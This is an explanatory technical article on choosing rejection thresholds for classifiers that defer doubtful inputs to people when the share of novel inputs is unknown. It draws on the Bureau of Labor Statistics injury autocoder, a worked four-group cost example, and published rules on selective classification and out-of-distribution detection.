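# Setting rejection thresholds for errors and novel inputs when the share of novel inputs is unknown

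## Classifiers that can decline to answer, and inputs they were not trained on

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Some classifiers have a reject option, a rule that withholds the answer on doubtful inputs and passes them to a person. Researchers call the study of such rules selective classification when the goal is to avoid ordinary mistakes, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection when the goal is to catch kinds of input that were missing from the training data. In both cases, someone has to choose a threshold, the number that separates the inputs the classifier answers from those it declines.

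Since 2014, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used a classifier that can decline to answer. The bureau's annual Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses collects roughly 300,000 short descriptions of workplace injuries, each of which needs codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the body part and a few other things. The classifier, called the autocoder, learned from past cases and produces a code and a probability for it. According to *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017), the autocoder assigns only the codes whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold, and staff assign the rest.

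Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes how the bureau chose its threshold. Expert panels recoded 1,000 cases to supply reference codes. For each threshold between 0 and 100%, the bureau took the machine's code above the threshold and the human code below it, compared the resulting mixture with the reference codes, and chose the threshold that gave the best overall quality. When the machine declined, the human code could still be wrong, since ordinary manual coding matched the experts on occupation only 68.3% of the time, compared with 74.3% for the machine.

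Some inputs are doubtful because they are ambiguous. The job title "firefighter/paramedic" fits two occupation codes, and the text doesn't indicate which to choose. The training data already includes many firefighters and paramedics, so more of it would not help much. People struggle with such cases too. Measure reports that when regional experts independently coded a random sample of 1,000 cases, pairs of experts agreed on average only 70.4% of the time.

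Doubtful inputs of another kind appeared in 2020, when the bureau's list had no code for COVID-19. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How COVID-19 is reflected in the SOII data*, such cases went under "other diseases due to viruses, not elsewhere classified", a residual code whose last published estimate had been 20 cases, for 2015. The 2020 estimate was 390,020, about a third of the 1,176,340 private-sector cases with at least one day away from work. A model trained on earlier years had almost no examples of this class to learn from. The cases were not entirely novel, because the residual class already existed, and the figures are survey estimates, which may not match the mix of texts that reached the autocoder.

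In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025), the automated share of injury-nature codes falls from 94% in 2019 to 73% in 2020, then rises to 95% in 2021. The table gives no cause, but Boon, Tomson and colleagues (2024), in *NLP in Practice*, put the label "COVID-19" on their chart of the same series. The threshold may explain part of the drop, because unfamiliar cases with low probabilities would go to people. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the automated share of occupation codes fell even further, from 90% to 65%, and catching COVID-19 doesn't change a worker's occupation. A decision by staff to code these cases by hand would fit the numbers about as well.

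### Scores, thresholds and three sorts of input

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe the standard setup. The classifier maps an input x to a class, and a score S(x) indicates how far to trust the answer. A common choice is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a neural network assigns to its top class. The rejector accepts x when S(x) is at least the threshold t and declines it otherwise. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, instead use one score for novelty and another for likely error, each with its own threshold, and accept an input only if it meets both thresholds. A combined rejector is any rule, with one score or several, that aims to decline both likely misclassifications and novel inputs.

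A familiar, or "in-distribution" (ID), input comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data. A novel, or "out-of-distribution", input has a true label outside the list of known classes, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong. Xia and Bouganis give the example of a photograph of a car shown to a classifier of pet breeds. Some authors also use "out-of-distribution" for covariate-shifted inputs, which belong to a known class but look different from the training data, such as a fracture described in abbreviations that no earlier employer used. The classifier may still label these inputs correctly. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift (new classes) from covariate shift (new appearances).

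### Conditional risk and likelihood ratio

In this invented example, every input falls into one of four groups. The rejector can tell which group an input belongs to but cannot distinguish between inputs in the same group.

| Group | Share of familiar inputs | Share of novel inputs | Conditional risk r | Likelihood ratio g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
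| C | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 20 |

Conditional risk, r(x), is the probability that the classifier is wrong on x, given that x is familiar. Group B contains the firefighter/paramedics. If its true class probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the best answer is the first class, which is wrong with probability 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. A real system can only estimate r, usually as one minus the maximum softmax probability, and the estimate can be poor.

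The likelihood ratio, g(x), is the density of x among novel inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. For group D it is 0.60 / 0.03 = 20, so a novel input is twenty times as likely as a familiar one to fall in D. Most inputs in D can still be familiar if novel inputs are rare. If 100 inputs in 10,000 are novel, D contains 60 of them and 297 of the 9,900 familiar inputs, so only about 17% of the inputs in D are novel.

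A group can be high on one of the two quantities and low on the other. The classifier makes many errors on group B, but almost no novel inputs fall there. It makes few errors on group C, which receives 30% of all novel inputs.

### Acceptance rates, selective risk and the operating point

With 1 − r as the score and a threshold of 0.90, the rejector accepts groups A (0.98) and C (0.95) and rejects B and D. The familiar acceptance rate, the fraction of familiar inputs that the rejector accepts, is 0.70 + 0.12 = 82%. The novel acceptance rate is 0.05 + 0.30 = 35%. Selective risk is the error rate on accepted familiar inputs, which is (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.12 × 0.05) / 0.82, or about 2.4%. The operating point is the threshold together with the rates it produces.

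If the rule instead uses the likelihood ratio alone and declines every input with g above 1, it accepts groups A and B. The familiar acceptance rate rises slightly to 85% and the novel acceptance rate drops to 10%, but the selective risk is 8.7% because the rule accepts all of group B.

Some papers define selective risk more broadly. Xia and Bouganis, like Li and colleagues, compute it over everything the rejector accepts and count each accepted novel input as an error. This version measures how often the answers users receive are wrong, which matters to them, but it changes with the number of novel inputs in the stream, unlike selective risk computed over familiar inputs only.

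To write down that dependence one needs a model of the stream. The usual one is a mixture. With π for the novel share, the fraction of deployment inputs that are novel, the density of deployment inputs is

(1 − π) × familiar density + π × novel density.

Xia and Bouganis use the same formula with α for the familiar share, so their α is 1 − π. The formula has no term for covariate-shifted inputs. It assumes that familiar inputs have the same distribution as in training, which is often untrue of real streams.

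### Which class is "positive"

Papers differ on which class they call positive, so readers need to check this before comparing results. Yang and colleagues treat normal inputs as the positive class, as do Xia and Bouganis when they plot novelty detection, so their true positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector accepts. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023), a false positive is a familiar input that the detector flags as novel, so novel inputs are the positive class. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) also treats novel images as positives.

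The confidence rule above has a true positive rate of 82% under the first convention and 65% under the second. A "false positive rate of 5%" is even more confusing, since it can mean that 5% of novel inputs are accepted or that 5% of familiar inputs are sent to a person unnecessarily. Li and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by writing "true accept" and "false accept". The terms "familiar acceptance rate" and "novel acceptance rate" also avoid it.

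### Two literatures and their late meeting

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) cites 1970 work by Chow and by Hellman on rejecting likely errors. Chow's rule compares two costs. Accepting x costs, on average, r(x) times the cost of an error, while declining x always costs one review. To minimize the average cost, the rule declines x exactly when r(x) exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs a tenth as much as a wrong code, the cutoff is 0.10, and the rule declines groups B and D, as the 0.90 confidence threshold did.

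Chow's rule is optimal when no inputs are novel. It does not use the likelihood ratio, and it accepts all of group C, which contains 30% of the novel inputs.

Novelty rejection is also older than its current name. Hendrickx and colleagues cite Dubuisson and Masson, who wrote about "distance rejection" in 1993, and a 2004 paper by Landgrebe and others on new kinds of data that emerge over time. The term "OOD detection" dates only from 2017, according to Yang and colleagues. That year, Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that one score, the maximum softmax probability, worked tolerably well for spotting both errors and novel inputs, which might have led researchers to merge the two subjects.

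Research on misclassification and research on novel inputs mostly continued separately. In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) attribute this partly to how each group tested its methods. Misclassification researchers assumed that all test inputs were familiar, so they needed only one dataset. Novelty researchers paired two datasets, such as CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (house numbers), and scored a method on how well it told them apart, regardless of whether the classifier labelled the familiar images correctly.

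Kim and colleagues proposed a single task, "unknown detection", in which correct predictions on familiar inputs count as known, and wrong predictions and novel inputs both count as unknown. For a classifier of lions and tigers, the unknowns include a misclassified tiger, a leopard and an aeroplane. On benchmarks built this way, an ensemble of networks did best overall. Methods that were good at detecting one kind of unknown tended to be poor at detecting the other, and popular novelty detectors could worsen the detection of misclassifications.

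Xia and Bouganis renamed the problem "selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data", or SCOD, to stress that the goal is good answers from the classifier. They also explained part of the conflict between detecting novel inputs and declining wrong answers. In one of their tests, a score called Energy separated familiar from novel images better than the maximum softmax probability did, but it was no better at separating novel images from correct predictions. The gain came from giving misclassified familiar images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. This helps novelty detection, because both groups are familiar, but it makes wrong answers harder to identify and decline.

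Narasimhan and colleagues later formally stated the joint problem and derived the rule that minimises its combined loss. But in 2026, Li and colleagues wrote that most existing work still treats the two problems independently.

### A threshold chosen in advance

In these formulations, the user can state some of the quantities by judgement, such as how serious an error is and how burdensome a review is. But Xia and Bouganis remark that the share of novel inputs lies outside the practitioner's control and that the practitioner's knowledge of it "is likely to be very limited".

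With a confidence threshold of 0.90 and 1% novel inputs, the rejector accepts 8,153 of 10,000 inputs, and 233 of those answers (2.9%) are wrong. If the novel share rises to one third, about the proportion that the residual virus code reached in 2020, the rejector accepts 5,970 of 9,000 inputs, and 1,170 of those answers (19.6%) are wrong. The classifier, the threshold and every number in the table are unchanged. The result would have been even worse if the extra novel inputs had fallen mostly in group C instead of group D.

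The Bureau of Labor Statistics had anticipated the difficulty in general terms. In a slide from before the pandemic, headed "What if something unexpected happens?", Measure advised moving slowly, keeping people involved, and holding back a sample of cases for continual reassessment. Such a sample can reveal a change once it has begun. That leaves open how to choose the threshold, which has to be in place on the first day, when the share and kind of novel inputs are still unknown.

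## How the share of novel inputs changes the cheapest rejection rule

Chow's rule does not account for inputs on which every possible answer is wrong. In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) extended the problem to include such inputs and derived the rejection rule that minimizes average loss. Their rule depends explicitly on π, the share of novel inputs, so we can calculate the effect of using the wrong value.

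Each possible outcome has a cost. In the version used here, the cost is 0 for a right answer on a familiar input and 1 for a wrong one. The cost is e1 for declining a familiar input, e2 for answering a novel input, and e3 for declining a novel input. The costs can take any values as long as e2 is larger than e3, which makes answering a novel input worse than declining it.

### Answering or declining a single input

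The average cost of a stream is a sum over its inputs, and the decision on one input doesn't change the cost of any other. Choosing the lower-cost option for each x separately therefore minimizes the average cost.

Write p(x) for the density of familiar inputs at x and q(x) for the density of novel ones. In the deployment stream these have weights 1 − π and π. If the classifier answers, it pays r(x) on average when x is familiar and e2 when x is novel. If it declines, it pays e1 or e3:

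cost of answering = (1 − π) · p(x) · r(x) + π · q(x) · e2

cost of declining = (1 − π) · p(x) · e1 + π · q(x) · e3

Declining is cheaper when the upper line is larger than the lower one. Moving the e3 term to the left, dividing both sides by (1 − π) · p(x), and writing g(x) for q(x)/p(x) gives the rule. Decline x when

r(x) + (e2 − e3) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > e1.

The fraction π/(1 − π) is the odds that an input is novel. When 20% of inputs are novel, the odds are 0.25, or one novel input for every four familiar ones. When the two sides are equal, either decision is optimal.

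The choice of class doesn't depend on π. Every class is equally wrong for a novel input, so the best answer is still the class with the lowest expected loss on familiar inputs. If π changes, an operator can keep the trained classifier and change only the rejector.

In the four-group example, let e1 be 0.25, e2 be 1 and e3 be 0. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel, group D contains 297 familiar inputs and 60 novel ones. Answering all of them costs 297 × 0.20 = 59.4 for errors on familiar inputs and 60 for the novel inputs, or 119.4 in total. Declining them all costs 297 × 0.25, or about 74. The classifier should therefore decline group D, even though about five in six of its inputs are familiar.

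When π is 0, the term with g disappears and the rule becomes "decline when r(x) > e1". This is Chow's rule as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) state it in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, sets up the same problem for a machine that reads symbols on maps. A wrong label incurs a loss of 1, a verdict of "doubt" incurs a loss of c, and the designer knows how common each class is. Hjort assumes here that every symbol belongs to a known class, and covers outliers, which belong to none, in a separate chapter. The 2023 rule with the g term handles both known classes and outliers in one inequality, but it requires knowing π.

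### Switching points in the four-group example

With the same costs, we can find the share of novel inputs at which declining each group starts to cost less than answering it. Setting the left side of the rule equal to 0.25 gives the odds, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the share.

Group B has a conditional risk of 0.40, which is above 0.25, so the classifier declines it at every π. For D, 0.20 + 20 × odds reaches 0.25 when the odds are 0.0025, a share of 0.25%. For C, 0.05 + 2.5 × odds reaches 0.25 when the odds are 0.08, a share of 0.08/1.08, or 7.4%. For A, 0.02 + 0.0714 × odds reaches 0.25 when the odds are 3.22, a share of 76.3%.

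The cheapest rule therefore changes three times as π rises. The table gives each rule's average cost on familiar inputs, on novel inputs, and over the whole stream at two values of π.

| Groups declined | Cheapest when π is | Cost per familiar input | Cost per novel input | Average at π = 1% | Average at π = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | below 0.25% | 0.0635 | 0.95 | 0.072 | 0.241 |
| B, D | 0.25% to 7.4% | 0.065 | 0.35 | 0.068 | 0.122 |
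| B, C, D | 7.4% to 76.3% | 0.089 | 0.05 | 0.089 | 0.081 |
| all | above 76.3% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.200 |

In the row for B and D, the familiar cost is the cost of reviews, (0.15 + 0.03) × 0.25 = 0.045, plus the cost of errors in the groups that the classifier still answers, 0.70 × 0.02 + 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.020. The novel cost is the fraction of novel inputs in A and C, 0.05 + 0.30, because each of those gets a wrong answer at a cost of 1 and declining a novel input has no cost.

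The cheapest rule starts to decline D when only one input in 400 is novel, because D's familiar inputs are already nearly bad enough to decline (0.20 against 0.25) and novel inputs are concentrated there. It starts to decline C at a much higher share, because declining C sends many inputs to review that the classifier would have got right.

### Why moving the threshold may not be enough

If the only task is to tell novel inputs from familiar ones, a wrong estimate of π does fairly little harm. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the likelihood ratio g is then the best score, however one weighs the two kinds of mistake, and that only the threshold varies. An operator with the wrong π still ranks inputs correctly and only needs to adjust the threshold.

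For a combined rejector, the ranking of inputs depends on π because the score is r(x) plus a multiple of g(x), and that multiple contains the odds. Each input can be plotted as a point with g on the horizontal axis and r on the vertical axis. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) describes the best selector for a closely related target as a straight line on such a chart. For the cost-based rule, the line meets the vertical axis at r = e1 whatever π is, and gets steeper as π rises. With the costs in the example, it meets the horizontal axis at g = 24.75 when π is 1%, and at g = 1 when π is 20%. Changing the threshold on a fixed score shifts the line but does not change its slope.

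Suppose an operator builds the score for a novel share of 20%, which gives the four groups scores of 5.2 (D), 0.675 (C), 0.483 (B) and 0.038 (A). The share turns out to be 1%, so the best rule is to decline B and D and answer C. But raising the threshold lets B through first, where the classifier is wrong 40% of the time. The operator can then decline D and C (0.111 per input), D alone (0.091) or nothing (0.095). All three are worse than leaving the threshold where it was (0.089), while the right score would give 0.068.

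The opposite mistake, building the score for a 1% share when the share is really 20%, can be corrected in this example. The score ranks the groups B, D, C, A, so an operator who learns the real share can lower the cut-off to include C. The same correction isn't guaranteed to work for other groups.

If all the costs are fixed, one can rank inputs by a score that does not depend on π. Raising π only adds inputs to the rejected set, so each input with r below e1 and g above 0 switches from accepted to rejected at its own odds, (e1 − r) / ((e2 − e3) · g). With these odds as the score, the rule rejects the lowest values first and always rejects inputs with r above e1. A change in π then moves only the cut-off. But the score depends on e1, so a change in the cost of a review reorders the inputs. The score also requires the value of g, and most novelty detectors supply only a ranking.

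Franc and colleagues give an artificial example in which fixing the weight leads to more errors. Three familiar classes lie along a line as overlapping bell curves, and the novel inputs form a narrow bell curve on top of one of them. Each method had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones, and to make as few errors as possible on the accepted familiar inputs, rather than minimise cost. The error rate was 15.7% using g alone, 14.3% using r + 0.2g, and 13.3% when the weight could vary. No threshold on r alone met both limits. The differences come entirely from how r and g were weighted, because every method used the same classifier and exact values of r and g.

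The share can also be hard to see in a formula. Narasimhan and colleagues derived a rule of the same form independently, with two constants, c_in for rejecting familiar inputs and c_out for accepting novel ones. Their rule declines x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · r(x) + c_out · g(x) > c_in.

They suggest that users can set these constants from what they know of the domain. But the constants depend on the novel share, π, as well as on how bad each mistake is, so a user who picks them by judgement is also guessing π, perhaps without noticing. For example, to reproduce the rule with e1 = 0.25, e2 = 1 and e3 = 0, a user needs c_in = 0.198 and c_out = 0.008 when π is 1%, and 0.167 for both when π is 20%.

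### What a wrong guess costs

An operator who plans for a novel share of 1% will decline B and D. If the true share is 20%, that rule costs 0.122 per input, compared with 0.081 for the best rule. An operator who plans for 20% will also decline C. If the true share is 1%, that rule costs 0.089 per input, compared with 0.068 for the best rule. Planning for 1% when the true share is 20% therefore adds 0.041 per input, about twice the 0.021 added by the opposite mistake.

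The two rules differ only in whether they answer or decline group C. Out of 10,000 inputs at a share of 20%, C holds 960 familiar inputs and 600 novel ones. Answering them gives a loss of 48 from errors on familiar inputs and 600 from novel inputs, while declining them gives a loss of 240, so guessing the share too low adds 408 to the loss. At a share of 1%, C holds 1,188 familiar inputs and 30 novel ones. Declining them gives a loss of 297 and answering them gives about 89, so guessing the share too high adds about 208.

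Which wrong guess wastes more depends on the two candidate shares, so guessing high is not always better. The waste grows in proportion to the distance between the true share and 7.4%, the switching point for C. A true share of 20% is 12.6 percentage points above that point and a true share of 1% is 6.4 points below it, which is why wrongly guessing low wastes about twice as much as wrongly guessing high. If the candidates are instead 1% and 10%, wrongly guessing high wastes more (0.021) than wrongly guessing low (0.008).

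Declining C unnecessarily wastes at most 0.024 per input, even if no novel inputs arrive, because C has only 12% of the familiar inputs and each needless review there adds 0.20. Answering C when novel inputs are common can waste up to 0.22 per input as their share approaches 76.3%. An operator who has only a range for π may care more about these extremes than about any single pair of guesses, which leads to worst-case methods for choosing a rule.

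Some errors in π add no cost. Guesses of 0.5% and 5%, for example, give the same rule because no switching point lies between them. In a real system, inputs rarely fall into four neat groups, so switching points would usually lie almost everywhere, and any error would change the rule for some inputs. A small error would still add little cost, because it would affect only inputs for which answering and declining have nearly the same cost.

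Chow's rule ignores novel inputs, which amounts to assuming that their share is zero. With these costs, it declines only B. At a true share of 1% it costs 0.072, hardly worse than the best rule, but at 20% it costs 0.241, three times as much as the best rule. Narasimhan and colleagues construct a case in which confidence doesn't help at all. Every known class is equally likely for every input, so the top class always has the same probability, and a confidence threshold must accept everything or decline everything, even though the chance that an input belongs to the unknown class can vary arbitrarily between inputs.

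### Putting every cost in one unit

The derivation adds up the costs of errors and reviews, which requires a common unit. Franc and colleagues concede that this is difficult in practice, because the loss on familiar inputs and the other costs often come in different physical units. Someone running an injury survey, for example, would have to compare a slightly wrong published estimate with a few minutes of a coder's time. The rule has no definite cut-off without a way to convert one unit into the other, and Franc and colleagues later replace the costs with limits on acceptance rates.

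The cost of a novel input matters as much as its frequency, because e2 − e3 and the odds enter the rule only as a product. Overstating either by a factor of ten has the same effect. If answering a novel input costs 10 instead of 1, C switches at a novel share of 0.8% instead of 7.4%. A precise estimate of π is therefore of little use without knowing whether a wrong answer on a novel input is as bad as an ordinary error or ten times worse.

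Setting e3 to 0 is also a convenience, since somebody still has to look at a declined novel input. If e3 is instead 0.25, the value used for any other review, the switching point for C moves from 7.4% to 9.6%. One could also argue for a negative e3, because finding a new kind of injury early has some value to the agency.

Finding the best rule by comparing costs one input at a time also requires the cost of each review to stay the same as the number of reviews grows. When the novel share rises from 1% to 20%, the share of all inputs sent to people by a rule that declines B and D rises from 18% to 27%. Declining C as well raises this to 43%. If the staff is fixed, the queue lengthens and each further review costs more, so the decision on one input affects the cost of the others.

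In *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) tune the weight of each kind of error instead of setting it in advance. Their method gives each recognition decision an uncertainty score, so that people can check the doubtful ones. The score is a weighted sum of the risks of accepting a stranger, confusing two known people and rejecting a known person, plus a penalty for poorly supported rejections. They tested it on a face-recognition benchmark with the system set to accept 10% of strangers, using a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering of the errors and 0 is a random one. Equal weights scored 0.44, and weights tuned on labelled validation data scored 0.83. The best weights differed between datasets and between thresholds, and they conclude that no fixed weighting works everywhere.

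The same paper fixes the prior probability of an unknown identity at 0.5 throughout, because earlier work found the method robust to this choice. Tuned weights may partly compensate for a wrong prior, but only while the deployment stream resembles the labelled validation set, and someone setting a threshold before the first novel input arrives has no such set.

### Knowing r and g

The rule uses the true conditional risk, but a real system has only an estimate. Suppose the classifier is overconfident on group B and estimates its risk at 0.20 instead of 0.40. B then appears worth answering until the novel share reaches 13%. At a true share of 1%, the operator declines only D, and the average loss is 0.091 per input. That is slightly more than the loss from mistaking a 1% share for 20%, even though the operator here knows π exactly.

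This weakness was known before the work on novel inputs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated class probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. This makes sense if a classifier is overconfident about only some classes, but setting the thresholds requires labelled familiar data.

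The likelihood ratio is harder to obtain because it depends on the distribution of novel inputs, which nobody has collected. In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues prove that no method can learn a near-optimal combined rejector from familiar data alone, however much there is, if it has to work for every possible pair of familiar and novel distributions. The proof does not rule out methods that assume something about novel inputs or use unlabelled data from deployment.

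A novelty detector's score can stand in for g, but it is usually on a different scale. This doesn't matter for pure novelty detection, where any score that ranks inputs in the same order as g works equally well with a suitable threshold. But the combined rule adds the score to r, so a detector that outputs ten times g has the same effect as overestimating the odds tenfold, even if its ranking is perfect.

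Experiments in the same 2024 paper suggest how much this matters. They used ImageNet photographs as the familiar inputs and scored each rejector by a combined risk, averaged over acceptance rates, where lower is better. The authors first estimated g from clean samples of the novel images, which they describe as impossible to get in practice. Adding r and this estimate, with the weight given by their formula, produced scores between 4.4 and 8.1 on five sets of novel images, compared with 9.4 to 17.5 for confidence alone and 11.2 to 14.1 for the estimated ratio alone.

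Replacing g with existing novelty scores removed much of the gain. On the set whose classes most resemble ImageNet's, the three best combinations of confidence and a novelty score got between 17.4 and 18.7, against 17.5 for confidence alone. On photographs of plants, two of the three got about 6.8, well below the 9.4 for confidence alone, and the third got 9.3. The theorem's form was right in all of these tests, but without a good estimate of g it helped little on the difficult images.

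Narasimhan and colleagues show that the excess loss of their plug-in rule is at most a constant times the average error in the estimated class probabilities and the estimated density ratio, with the ratio converted to a number between 0 and 1. They average the error over an equal mixture of familiar and novel inputs, so the bound can be large even if the estimates are accurate on familiar inputs.

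### A mixture that stays the same

The rule uses a single value of π, but Franc and colleagues remark that the share is often nonstationary as well as unknown. Suppose it is 1% on half of all days and 20% on the other half, with equally many inputs each day. Since the cost of any fixed rule is linear in π, the best fixed rule is the one for the average share, 10.5%. It declines B, C and D, at a cost of 0.085 per input. An operator who knew each morning which kind of day it was could adjust the rule and reduce the cost to 0.075. So the fixed rule is still useful when the share changes, provided that the operator knows the long-run average, but it misses any reduction in cost from adjusting.

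A change in the mix of familiar inputs moves the switching points themselves. If descriptions of type C become twice as common among familiar inputs, at the expense of A, the likelihood ratio for C falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and its switching point rises from 7.4% to 13.8%. An operator who correctly measures a novel share of 10% but still uses the old switching point would then decline C when answering it is cheaper. The rule can also fail on covariate-shifted inputs, which the mixture leaves out, because the classifier's error rate on them may be very different from r. The novel distribution can change as well, which alters g even when π stays the same.

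## Which rejection targets can be met without knowing the share

An operator who doesn't know π can set a target for a rate computed only on familiar inputs or only on novel inputs, because such a rate doesn't depend on π. Rates computed over the whole stream, or over all the inputs the classifier answers, change with π.

The table shows this for one fixed rule in the four-group example, "decline B and D". This rule accepts 82% of familiar inputs and 35% of novel ones. The weighted sum weights its two parts equally, and the average cost uses the same costs as before (e1 = 0.25, e2 = 1, e3 = 0).

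| Target | Depends on π | π = 1% | π = 10% | π = 30% | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar acceptance rate | no | 82% | 82% | 82% | held-out familiar inputs |
| Novel acceptance rate | no | 35% | 35% | 35% | a sample of novel inputs |
| Selective risk | no | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | labelled familiar inputs |
| Weighted sum of selective risk and novel acceptance | no | 18.7% | 18.7% | 18.7% | labelled familiar inputs and a sample of novel ones |
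| Rejections as a share of all inputs | yes | 18.5% | 22.7% | 32.1% | a count during deployment |
| Novel inputs among the accepted | yes | 0.4% | 4.5% | 15.5% | expert review of accepted inputs |
| Total error among the accepted | yes | 2.9% | 6.9% | 17.5% | expert review of accepted inputs |
| Average cost per input | yes | 0.068 | 0.094 | 0.151 | expert review, plus agreed costs |

Selective risk excludes novel inputs, so it can stay constant while users receive more wrong answers. When 30% of inputs are novel, it is still 2.4%, but 17.5% of the answers that users receive are wrong.

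A target that doesn't depend on π, the share of novel inputs, can still be hard to check. Measuring the novel acceptance rate, for example, takes a sample of novel inputs, which the operator usually lacks before deployment. The total number of rejections does depend on π, but the operator can count them as soon as the system is running, without labelling anything.

The π-free rows also assume that familiar inputs are distributed as they were in training. If type B descriptions rose from 15% to 30% of familiar inputs, replacing type A descriptions, the familiar acceptance rate would fall from 82% to 67% even with no novel inputs. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that the few studies of selective classification under changing data concentrate on new classes and neglect covariate shift. It argues that covariate shift is the more common problem for models that link images to text, because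 their label lists are large and easy to change.

### Limits on both acceptance rates

In the 2023 paper that derived the cost-based rule, Franc and colleagues also define a rejection target that doesn't use costs. The user sets a minimum familiar acceptance rate and a maximum novel acceptance rate, and the best rule has the lowest selective risk within those limits. None of these three quantities depends on π, so the best rule doesn't either.

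Suppose a rule must accept at least 80% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. Accepting group A covers 70% of familiar inputs and 5% of novel ones. The other 10 points of familiar inputs have to come mainly from B, where the classifier is often wrong, or from C, where many novel inputs fall. Taking them all from C would raise novel acceptance to 30%, which is over the limit. Using only B would meet both limits but give a selective risk of 6.8%. At every π, the best rule adds a random 45% of C and a random 31% of B, for a selective risk of 4.4%.

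The theorem allows for random acceptance when many inputs have exactly the same score. With continuous scores, ties at the cut-off are rare, so an ordinary threshold is enough.

Some pairs of limits cannot be met together. In the example, no rule accepts 82% of familiar inputs while accepting fewer than 9% of novel ones. Franc and colleagues suggest plotting the attainable pairs before choosing one, which again requires a sample of novel inputs.

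Narasimhan and colleagues describe a related target, from Katz-Samuels and others, that gets around part of this difficulty. It minimizes novel acceptance subject to limits on familiar rejections and familiar errors. If the rule rejects exactly 18% of familiar inputs, the acceptance rate over an unlabelled mixture is

(1 − π) × 0.82 + π × novel acceptance rate.

Because the first term is fixed, lowering the acceptance rate over the mixture also lowers the acceptance rate for novel inputs. The operator can therefore minimize the mixture's rate without knowing π or which inputs are novel. Narasimhan and colleagues note that this method fails when the limit applies to all rejections, because the first term can then change too.

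### Purity and total error among accepted inputs

Franc and colleagues suggest that if π is known, a limit on purity may be more suitable than one on novel acceptance. Purity, which they call precision, is the fraction of accepted inputs that are familiar. With F for the familiar acceptance rate and N for the novel one, it equals

(1 − π) · F / [(1 − π) · F + π · N].

Their "bounded precision-recall model" minimizes selective risk subject to a minimum purity and a minimum F. Rearranging the formula shows what a minimum purity κ means for novel inputs:

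N ≤ F · [(1 − π)/π] · [(1 − κ)/κ].

A purity target therefore limits the share of novel inputs a rule can accept, and the limit tightens as π rises. With F at 82% and a required purity of 99%, the rule may accept up to 82% of novel inputs when π is 1%, 7.5% when π is 10%, and 1.9% when π is 30%. When π is 1%, the target adds no constraint, since a classifier that answered everything would meet it. When π is above 12.4%, no rule in the four-group example can meet it, even by accepting only group A.

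In the artificial example with three bell curves, a quarter of all inputs are novel. When Franc and colleagues replaced the 20% limit on novel acceptance with a purity of at least 90%, the lowest error rate fell slightly, from 13.3% to 12.9%, because the new limit was slightly looser. By the same arithmetic, a purity of 90% permits novel acceptance of 23.3% at that share. If they had assumed a share of 10%, the same purity would have permitted 70%.

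A limit on total error behaves in much the same way. If at most 5% of answers may be wrong, the rule that declines B and D meets the limit until π reaches 5.9%. Declining C as well meets it until π reaches 30.7%, and beyond that no rule does. Whether an operator can keep a promise of a 5% error rate therefore depends on the share of novel inputs as well as on the classifier.

One of Xia and Bouganis's measures sets the threshold so that the rejector accepts 95% of the familiar inputs that the classifier labels correctly. This takes only labelled familiar data, so the threshold doesn't depend on π, the share of novel inputs. But the risk they report at that threshold does depend on π, because it covers all accepted inputs, both familiar and novel.

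They also varied the mix on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, with several sets of novel images pooled together. Plain confidence was the best score when familiar errors made up most of the risk. As novel inputs became more common, other scores improved relative to it and some overtook it, so the share can change which method looks best. Li and colleagues' DS-F1 and DS-AURC measures also use a pooled set of familiar and novel inputs, so a comparison based on them holds for the proportions in that set.

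The share of novel inputs in a benchmark is rarely realistic. More than half of the inputs in some benchmark sets were novel, so Franc and colleagues chose measures that don't involve π for their experiments. This is a good reason to use such measures for comparing methods, where nobody has to deal with the resulting workload or errors.

### A budget for all rejections

Narasimhan and colleagues limit total rejections because, they say, this quantity is more intuitive for a practitioner to constrain. Staffing is a stronger reason. A reviewer has to open every rejected input, familiar or novel, so the workload depends on the total. That total rises with π even when the familiar acceptance rate stays the same.

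Their problem is to minimize

(1 − c) × (fraction of familiar inputs accepted and wrong) + c × (novel acceptance rate)

while rejecting at most a fraction b of all inputs. The weight c, between 0 and 1, expresses how bad it is to accept novel inputs.

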